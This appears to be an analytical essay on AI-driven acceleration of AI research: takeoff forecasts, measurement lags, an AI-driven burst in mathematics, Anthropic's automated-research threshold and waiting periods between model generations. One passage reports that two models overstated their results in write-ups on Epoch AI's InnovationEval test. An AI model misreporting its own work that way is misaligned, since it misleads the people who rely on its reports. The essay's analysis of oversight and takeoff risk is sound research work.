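If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in two steps. Capability depends on training compute and software. If the two normally contribute equally, and training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Software progress in turn depends on researchers and experiments. If these also count equally, and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, tripling software progress takes nine times as much research labour.

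Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that the speed-up in labour initially needed to be four to nine times. It may now need to be about ten times, because a year of faster progress has used up easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

The estimate depends heavily on its starting value. With METR's 1.4 in place of 2, the same two steps give a labour speed-up of only about three. The match with what staff report is also weaker than it looks. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing, and partly because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

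The tenfold figure is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's count of automated work. Chan and colleagues report that in August AI completed 26% of the work with only high-level supervision. Automating that share would by itself make research only about 1.35 times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, people would have to do the other 74% more than seven times as fast as before, with AI's help. The automated share has probably risen since August, which would narrow the gap, but a threefold to fivefold labour speed-up still seems to fit the count better than a tenfold one.

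### What agents finish by themselves

OpenAI has published more detail than Anthropic about what its agents do. The first instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, reports 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work in its research organisation. In May, the agents had still worked less time than the people. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August. The second instalment reports that this had risen to $2,400 by October.

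Spending and agent hours are inputs, and results have grown more slowly. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate doubled in seven months, while spending per researcher quadrupled in about two months. More spending can still produce more research if agents attempt more tasks, but agent hours are a poor measure of research capacity.

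Success also varied a lot by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users. In the six months before September, people intervened at least once in more than half of the longer tasks that succeeded (those that would take a person four to eight hours). OpenAI found that high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what its agents wrote. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded and how long they would have taken people, so all these rates are approximate.

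This unevenness favours the research-capacity model, in which AI takes over some kinds of work long before others. A late jump is still possible if people keep doing the planning until one new AI system can do it.

METR's time horizons show a smoother rise. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months (roughly 110 days), somewhat faster than the 131 days in the data Tadepalli used. The best public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour on METR's tasks in March 2025. A fixed doubling time means steady exponential growth, without a jump. This is consistent with both accounts, because a single system could also approach a critical level of ability through steady growth.

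However, METR's 27 hours and OpenAI's 46% are hard to reconcile. If agents complete a little under half of the research tasks that take two to four hours, their time horizon on real research is about three hours, a ninth of METR's figure. Part of the difference may come from how the two organisations estimate human time. The rest is probably real, since a researcher's daily requests often lack the clear goals of METR's tasks. Ninefold is about three doublings, so agents' time horizon on everyday research would be 11 months behind their horizon on METR's tests if both followed the same trend, though nobody has shown that they do.

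### Tests of whole research projects

Agents do much worse when they have to come up with the idea themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test in which an agent must invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper it has never seen. In the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

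OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, although they ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still didn't fully solve the task.

The comparison is demanding because Epoch AI chose a human idea that had worked, and most ideas researchers try don't. A fairer test of the average researcher would give several people the same starting point and budget, and few of them would be likely to invent this method. The comparison also uses only one method, so a different choice might have produced a very different score. Still, the test measures the right thing, because an AI company gains most from the few ideas that work.

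Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions from completed studies that had not yet been published. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions make a very small sample, but the agents failed in the same way as in Epoch AI's test. They could build and run things but misjudged what was worth concluding or trying.

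A similar gap appears in ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's capability index. METR's estimate for Anthropic depends on a version of that index, so a doubling in the index's growth need not mean that useful research ability is growing twice as fast.

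These results count against the idea that AI is already close to running the whole loop, but they don't favor either account of how an explosion would begin. The missing ability to pick good ideas could be the threshold that one future system crosses, or it could be another task that AI takes over gradually.

### Is the loop too weak?

In September, Ramez Naam, a technology writer who is usually optimistic, saw no sign of runaway acceleration. He accepts that AI is helping to improve itself and expects progress to stay extremely fast. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) calculates that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that each advance takes more resources than the last and that companies may need better AI just to keep up their present pace.

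METR's assessment, which came out six weeks later, weakens that last point, but much of the argument still holds. Suppose people and new chips alone would produce steady progress, and a fixed fraction k of every gain comes back as a further gain. In the long run, progress is 1/(1−k) times as fast as it would be without the loop. If Naam is right, k is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the loop makes progress only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast. METR's figure of 1.9 implies a k of at most about 0.47, which assumes the loop caused the entire speed-up. That is much higher than Naam's estimate but less than half of the k of 1 that the loop needs to sustain itself.

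A doubled pace can therefore come from a loop well below break-even. But the calculation assumes that the loop has settled, and AI took over much of this work only in the past year. If the loop is still getting stronger, its full effect has not yet shown, so k could be higher than 0.47. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, research productivity rose 9% per index point against the 15% needed, so the loop was about 60% as strong as it had to be. On this evidence, Naam's five to ten looks too pessimistic to me.

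 Even a precise measurement would leave the outcome open, because, as Ord warned, a loop's strength today does not determine its strength next year.

### The burst in mathematics

The clearest sudden change of 2026 happened in another field, mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the six months to early December. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem.

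OpenAI released the largest batch, 372 results from an unreleased model, on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it produced results for roughly one in eleven. Of the 372 results, 63% are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. Each took about three hours of computing on average and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost every result came from a single agent responding to a single prompt.

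This is the best evidence of the year for the single-system account. OpenAI had used swarms of 10,000 agents for some earlier results, but Leech and colleagues point out that the cost here was too low for that. The change was in what one agent could do in an afternoon. Large numbers of runs still helped, because the model had to be tried on 4,000 problems to find the few hundred it could solve.

### How steady progress produces a burst

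An AI that improves steadily can still produce a sudden burst of results. Suppose every mathematical problem has a difficulty score, and people have solved nearly everything below 100. The open problems then start at about 100, and many of them are just above it. An AI can at first solve problems up to 60, and it improves by five points a month. For eight months it solves no open problems. In the ninth month it moves from 100 to 105, and if there are 50 open problems in that range, it solves all 50.

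AI progress in mathematics was very fast all along, but until the last year hardly any of it showed up in a count of open problems solved. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve any high-school competition problems in 2024. They won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and were solving minor open problems early in 2026. That autumn, a model solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Anyone who had tested the models on problems that people had already solved would have seen the results on open problems coming.

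Results can also jump when a task requires a long argument, because one wrong step can ruin a proof. The table shows the chance of getting 200 steps right in a row each time the error rate per step halves.

| Chance of an error at each step | Chance that all 200 steps are right |
|---|---|
| 4% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 13% |
| 0.5% | 37% |
| 0.25% | 61% |

The first halving makes almost no visible difference, while the third makes success common rather than rare. Real models can correct some of their errors, which makes the curve less steep.

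A burst of this kind is also limited by the number of unsolved problems. At the pace of the past six months, the remaining 68 of the 100 most-discussed problems would be solved in about 13 months, and the count could then rise no further, however capable the models had become.

The rise in Anthropic's automated share of research tasks from 1% to 26% may have a similar explanation. Suppose the difficulty of the company's research tasks follows a bell curve and AI's ability rises evenly. If five months of improvement take the automated share from 1% to 26%, the previous five months would have taken it from 0.003% to 1%, and the next five would take it to 85%. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows how the difficulty of research tasks is distributed. But it shows that the burst in mathematics and the leap in Anthropic's figure could each come from a steady rise in underlying ability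 as well as from a jump, so neither is good evidence of a jump.

### Could AI research go the same way?

Patel thinks solving well-defined problems in bulk should be worth more in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians care about understanding, so they value a new theory more than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies mostly care whether a method makes training cheaper or models smarter, and care little about why it works.

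He also suspects that AI research has its own stock of findable ideas. His example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models, published in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that someone could have invented it two years earlier, because its central component, attention, was already known. Finding such ideas takes persistence and wide reading across neighbouring fields, and current models are very good at it.

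Ord objects that there is little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He concedes that AI's progress has leaned towards easily checked work, such as finding counterexamples, but he may be conceding too much. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder finds that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

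The harder problem for Patel is that training methods are expensive to check. A computer can cheaply verify a formal proof and reject a false one, but a laboratory has to train a model to find out whether a training method works. If each of 4,000 proposed methods needed a $10,000 experiment, the batch would cost $40 million, and some of the methods that passed would still fail on larger models. Theorems also add up more reliably than training methods, because a proof stays valid whatever else people prove. Two methods that each save 10% may save little more than 10% together if they fix the same inefficiency.

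A burst of progress in AI research is therefore plausible, but it would probably be slower than the one in mathematics and would depend more on chips. It would also matter more for an intelligence explosion, because each useful method would directly add to research capacity, unlike a theorem about prime numbers.

InnovationEval is the closest test of Patel's argument, and so far its results count against him. But models that achieve 15% of a human method's gain might still be close to a burst, just as models solved hardly any famous open problems shortly before they solved dozens. Epoch AI could check by rerunning the test on the models that produced the autumn's proofs, using a human method too recent to be in their training data.

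## How fast would takeoff be under each account?

A takeoff can be fast because the acceleration starts abruptly, because it becomes steep, or because it produces a lot of progress before it slows. Suppose three companies have been doing research at the same pace. At the first, a new model triples the pace overnight, and it stays at that level. At the second, research gets 10% faster every month. At the third, research runs 100 times as fast for one week, then returns to its old pace when the company runs out of improvements.

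Two years later, the first company has made six years' worth of progress, the second 7.7, and the third just under four. The second company's pace is almost ten times what it was, though no month was more than 10% faster than the one before.

The single-system threshold model mainly predicts an abrupt start and implies much less about what follows. Good expected a machine that surpassed everyone to design a better one, but he gave no figure for how much better it would be or how long the work would take. Progress after the start is fast only if each generation brings large gains and arrives soon, and it goes far only if there is a lot left to improve. The same conditions apply in the research-capacity model once AI does most of the research, so the two accounts disagree mostly about the start. In the research-capacity model, progress can speed up as gradually as it did at the second company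 and still become very fast.

Forecasters also measure speed differently. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, considers the terms AGI and superintelligence too vague to time a takeoff by. Cotra suggests looking at fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asking how many years each calendar year's progress would have taken at the old human pace. By that measure, a takeoff could be slow even if AI improved very quickly. Most of the forecasts below are about AI itself.

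### If AI took over all the research at once

Davidson and Houlden's simulation for Forethought has separate inputs for the takeoff's start, steepness and extent. It begins when a company deploys AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This multiplies research labour by 900, while the supply of chips stays fixed. Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. The returns to research, r, then determine whether progress accelerates further. Software can improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits.

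The range for the initial speed-up comes largely from guesses. Five AI researchers estimated that overall AI progress would speed up by a factor of 2 to 20, with a geometric mean of 5. Since the simulation attributes half of recent progress to software, a fivefold overall speed-up would require software to improve about 10 times as fast. When the same researchers estimated each source of the speed-up separately, their answers implied a factor of 28.

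The simulation gives these chances of compressing several years of AI progress, at the recent pace, into a short period:

| Progress achieved | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

The assumed initial speed-up largely determines the one-year figures. If software progress jumped to its new pace and stayed there, three years of overall progress in one year would require a sixfold speed-up in software. Under the simulation's assumed distribution, the chance of an initial speed-up that large is 60%. Ten years of progress in one would require a 20-fold speed-up, which has a 17% chance. The full simulation, with feedback included, gives 57% and 18%. Over a year, the runs in which progress slows or approaches its limits seem to roughly offset those in which it accelerates.

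Feedback matters much more over four months. Making three years of progress in that time requires an 18-fold speed-up. The initial speed-up alone would be enough in only 21% of cases, about half the 40% in which the simulation reaches that pace. Making ten years of progress in four months requires a 60-fold speed-up, which no run has at the start.

Three years of progress is roughly the improvement from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT. Six years would correspond to about a million times as much effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better software). Drawing on another researcher's estimate, Davidson and Houlden suggest that this increase could turn 30,000 expert-level AI researchers into 30 million superintelligent ones, each thinking four times as fast as before. Thirty years of progress in one year would take 30 orders of magnitude of improvement or a radically new approach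 to AI, so they do not expect it with current methods.

The simulation starts on the day of full automation, which makes that day look like a trigger. Forethought's broad conclusion still holds in another version, where AI improves gradually from its present abilities to full automation and speeds up research along the way. Both versions leave out pauses for people to understand new systems or check that they are safe. They also assume that extra thinking can keep speeding up research on the same chips, which favours a fast takeoff.

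### From one milestone to the next

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, expected a faster takeoff. Their forecast accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies race to build superintelligence. The forecast has four milestones. A superhuman coder matches the best human engineer at the coding that AI research needs, but works faster and more cheaply. A superhuman AI researcher matches the best human researcher at all of AI research, also faster and more cheaply. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better than any person at AI research. The last milestone is artificial superintelligence (ASI), which they define as AI that is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task.

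The estimate for each step starts with how long people would take without help from AI or more chips, then accounts for how much AI would speed up the work. The dates assume that the first superhuman coder appears in March 2027.

| Milestone | Speed-up of software research | Median time people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years, or none | March 2027 |
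| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
| ASI | 2,000 | – | April 2028 |

A rough check shows how 118 years of human work could fit into about a year. The geometric mean of a 5-fold and a 25-fold speed-up is about 11, so four years of work would take a little over four months. By the same method, the next 19 years of work would take about three months, and the last 95 years less than two. Each step takes less time than the one before because the speed of research grows by more than the amount of work.

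The estimates become extremely uncertain towards the end of takeoff. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for how long the last step would take people working without AI is 2.4 years to a million years, and their range for the arrival of ASI is June 2027 to beyond 2100. Forethought gives only about a 20% chance that the explosion would be faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland's median.

In the simulation, the speed-up rises continuously from 5 to 25 and beyond, without a jump when AI reaches one of these milestones. The first three milestones depend on the number and speed of AI agents as well as their ability. The company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, each working 30 times as fast, so one brilliant system working at human speed would not qualify.

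The forecast allows for something like a trigger. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, or very close to one, perhaps because the two skills turn out to be much the same. If one model had both skills, research would jump straight to 25 times its unaided speed. With a superhuman coder alone, coding would become about 100 times as fast but research as a whole only five times as fast, because experiments and decisions about what to try would still take time. They give a 30% chance that getting from coder to researcher would be a scientific problem that takes people years to solve.

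### The forecasts of November 2026

Several forecasters moved their dates earlier because METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Cotra concluded that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

A simple example shows how compounding could be that quick. Suppose AI doubled the pace of progress over the past year. If every further doubling takes the same amount of progress, the next one takes six months, the one after it three, and infinitely many doublings fit into the coming year. But if every doubling takes twice as much progress as the last, each one lasts another 12 months, and a year from now the pace will be only four times the original. Cotra's extrapolation shows how little time there might be, but the past year looks the same in both cases, so the data are no better evidence for it than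 for the slower path.

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, made a larger set of calculations. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Roughly, this means a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

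Some of their methods include no feedback. A straight-line projection of AI's research taste reaches the superhuman researcher in July or September 2027. Projecting Anthropic's counts of automated tasks gives late 2027, and projecting how much faster its staff say they work gives the middle of 2028. The full model, which includes feedback, gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match METR's estimate. They get a later date if the runs must also match the smaller speed-up of May 2026. A trend can thus reach full automation within about a year and a half, even without further acceleration.

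These methods are not independent, because most of them use data from Anthropic, and the METR assessment influenced the forecasters most. The forecasters' own model had also failed badly, and they have not settled why. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November, but they now interpret METR's figures as implying a speedup that large by then.

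In that model, too, the milestones are points on a curve. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) treats coding as automated once effective computing power reaches a certain level. One way it estimates that level is to take the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, subtract one, and extrapolate how quickly the result doubles. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, for example, the next doublings take them to 2, 3 and 5 times. AI's contribution grows from almost nothing, and the forecasters choose which point in that growth counts as the automated coder.

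A continuous takeoff can still be fast, and the clearest sign of this is Christiano's own forecast. In 2018 he argued that weaker AI would speed up the world before very powerful AI arrived. He now gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

| Forecast | Main assumption | Result | Role of the threshold |
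|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Research labour rises 900-fold, with chips fixed | About 60% chance of three years' progress in one | Start of the simulation |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | AI's speed-up rises from 5 to 2,000 | About a year from superhuman coder to ASI | Markers on a curve |
| Cotra | The acceleration at Anthropic compounds | Superintelligence within a year, by naive extrapolation | None |
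| Lifland and colleagues | Recent trends continue or strengthen | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 | Markers on a curve |
| Christiano, in Patel | Nobody slows AI development down | One-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year | Level of the final outcome |

None of the five needs one system to set off the acceleration, and neither do less dramatic forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He says recursive self-improvement has no single starting moment, though it is still useful to speak of a point when it is clearly under way. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the researcher Ege Erdil sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it at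 more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

### How much warning would there be?

If weaker systems speed up research, their effects should provide warning of a takeoff. This has already happened to some extent. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the current AI-driven speed-up puts the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. But this warning surprised even people who had spent years forecasting a takeoff.

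It may also leave little time. At the imaginary company whose research gets 10% faster each month, the pace takes about 17 months to go from two to ten times its starting level. In the compounding example, where each doubling of the pace takes half as long as the last, the same increase takes less than ten months. A government that needed a year to pass a law would have enough time in the first case but not the second.

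Measurements also arrive late, because test scores reveal faster progress only after the research behind them is over. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic changed a warning to investors in its stock market listing documents. In October 2026 the company said it might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened.

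A delay in measuring the pace of progress matters more the faster that pace is rising. Suppose the best available figure always describes the pace six months ago. The true pace is then twice the reported one if it doubles every six months, and four times the reported one if it doubles every three.

Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further. This is some evidence that the acceleration could continue, but weak evidence about how fast progress could get, because a shortage of experiments that would cap progress at ten times the old pace might be barely noticeable at twice the old pace.

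Under the single-system threshold model, an early speedup like this would not help predict when the explosion would begin. Research could stay at twice its old speed for several years until one model gained the missing judgement. A company would therefore have to test directly whether each new model can choose research directions, not just carry them out.

### Could one developer pull far ahead?

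A single system with an enormous advantage could get far ahead of every rival, as Yudkowsky expected, but a smooth acceleration can also produce a large gap. Suppose a second company follows the same path as the one whose research gets 10% faster every month, but starts six months later. When it starts, the leader is eight months' worth of progress ahead, measured at the old pace. Eighteen months after that, the second company is still six months behind on the calendar, but the leader is 45 months' worth of progress ahead by the same measure.

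Whether such a lead lasts depends partly on security. According to Patel, Christiano argues that AI companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence during the explosion, and the companies could no longer risk slowing down, even if they saw their models going wrong. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself.

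If only one system's ability matters, a thief who copies the system catches up immediately. In the research-capacity model, the thief also needs chips to run it. With λ at 0.6 in the growth equation, a rival with the same model but a fifth of the computing power would progress about 38% as fast. Theft would erase the leader's head start, but a leader with far more chips would begin to pull ahead again. Stealing only the training method would help less at first, because the thief would still have to train the model.

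### What Anthropic's threshold measures

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, sets a threshold for automated AI research that can be reached in two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. This is close to the automation threshold. The second is a "dramatic acceleration", in which AI capabilities as a whole improve twice as fast as they otherwise would.

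The doubled pace must exceed both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without that help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. That last condition is the closest to a test of whether the feedback loop is near break-even, which can't be determined from a doubled pace alone.

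Doubling the pace is also much harder than it sounds. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple over some period, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold gain in the same period. If computing power still only tripled, algorithmic efficiency would have to increase 27-fold.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy put more weight on what a model could do. In March 2025 the company separated two levels, one for fully automating entry-level AI research and a higher one for dramatically accelerating progress. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower one, but said this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. It then rewrote the policy, and in April it clarified that "double" referred to AI progress as a whole, not to how much researchers get done.

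The present rule fits the research-capacity model better, but it also covers part of the single-system account. If one new model could suddenly do every researcher's job, it would meet the first condition before anyone could measure a faster pace of research. A model that could do all but a few kinds of the work might speed up research enormously without meeting that condition, so the company would have to rely on the second one.

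METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the threshold, and agreed with the company that they posed little catastrophic risk. According to Zinner, however, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it by then.

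On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold and did not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers. The next day it announced in a filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the whole research effort is heading.

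A threshold at twice the old pace is useful for deciding when to act, though little changes inside a company as it goes from 1.97 to 2.03 times that pace. Once it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to keep records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security problems and dangerous behaviour. It also plans to test its models' values thoroughly and do more ambitious security research. The rule includes expected acceleration, so the company can start before the lagging figures are available. But outsiders cannot check the expectation, because METR was not free to publish the forecasts it saw for future models.

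### Waiting periods and generation times

A company can also slow the loop directly. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future AI, and may lengthen the wait later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic推迟下一代AI模型训练至明年1月 呼吁立法限制AI自我进化* (2026). Anthropic has also delayed training its next model from November to January.

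A wait like this limits how short each generation can be. The table shows yearly growth, assuming that each round of the loop doubles capability and consists only of training and the wait.

| Training time | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16-fold | 11-fold | 5-fold | 4-fold |
| 1 month | 4,096-fold | about 300-fold | 16-fold | 8-fold |

A fixed wait between generations slows progress only a little when training is slow, but a great deal when training is quick. It does not limit how much each generation improves on the last, and older models can continue doing research during the wait. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, told reporters that neither a 14-day nor a 90-day wait would contain the risk. A 14-day wait would not be enough if training times fell to a month, according to the table's figures.

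Ord's proposal that leading companies report their generation times would fit well with such a rule. A company enforcing a waiting period has to record when each model finished training and when it began to work on its successor, and a report would consist mostly of those dates. Release dates are a poor substitute because companies use models internally before releasing them to the public.

If reported build times fell from twelve months to six and then to three, outsiders would know that the rounds of improvement were getting shorter, even if they could not see how much each one achieved. If the times stayed at three months, any further acceleration would have to come from larger gains per round. The reports would be less useful as a warning of a single-system trigger, because the first model to cross the threshold would have taken as long to build as its predecessors, and the shorter times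 would appear only afterwards.
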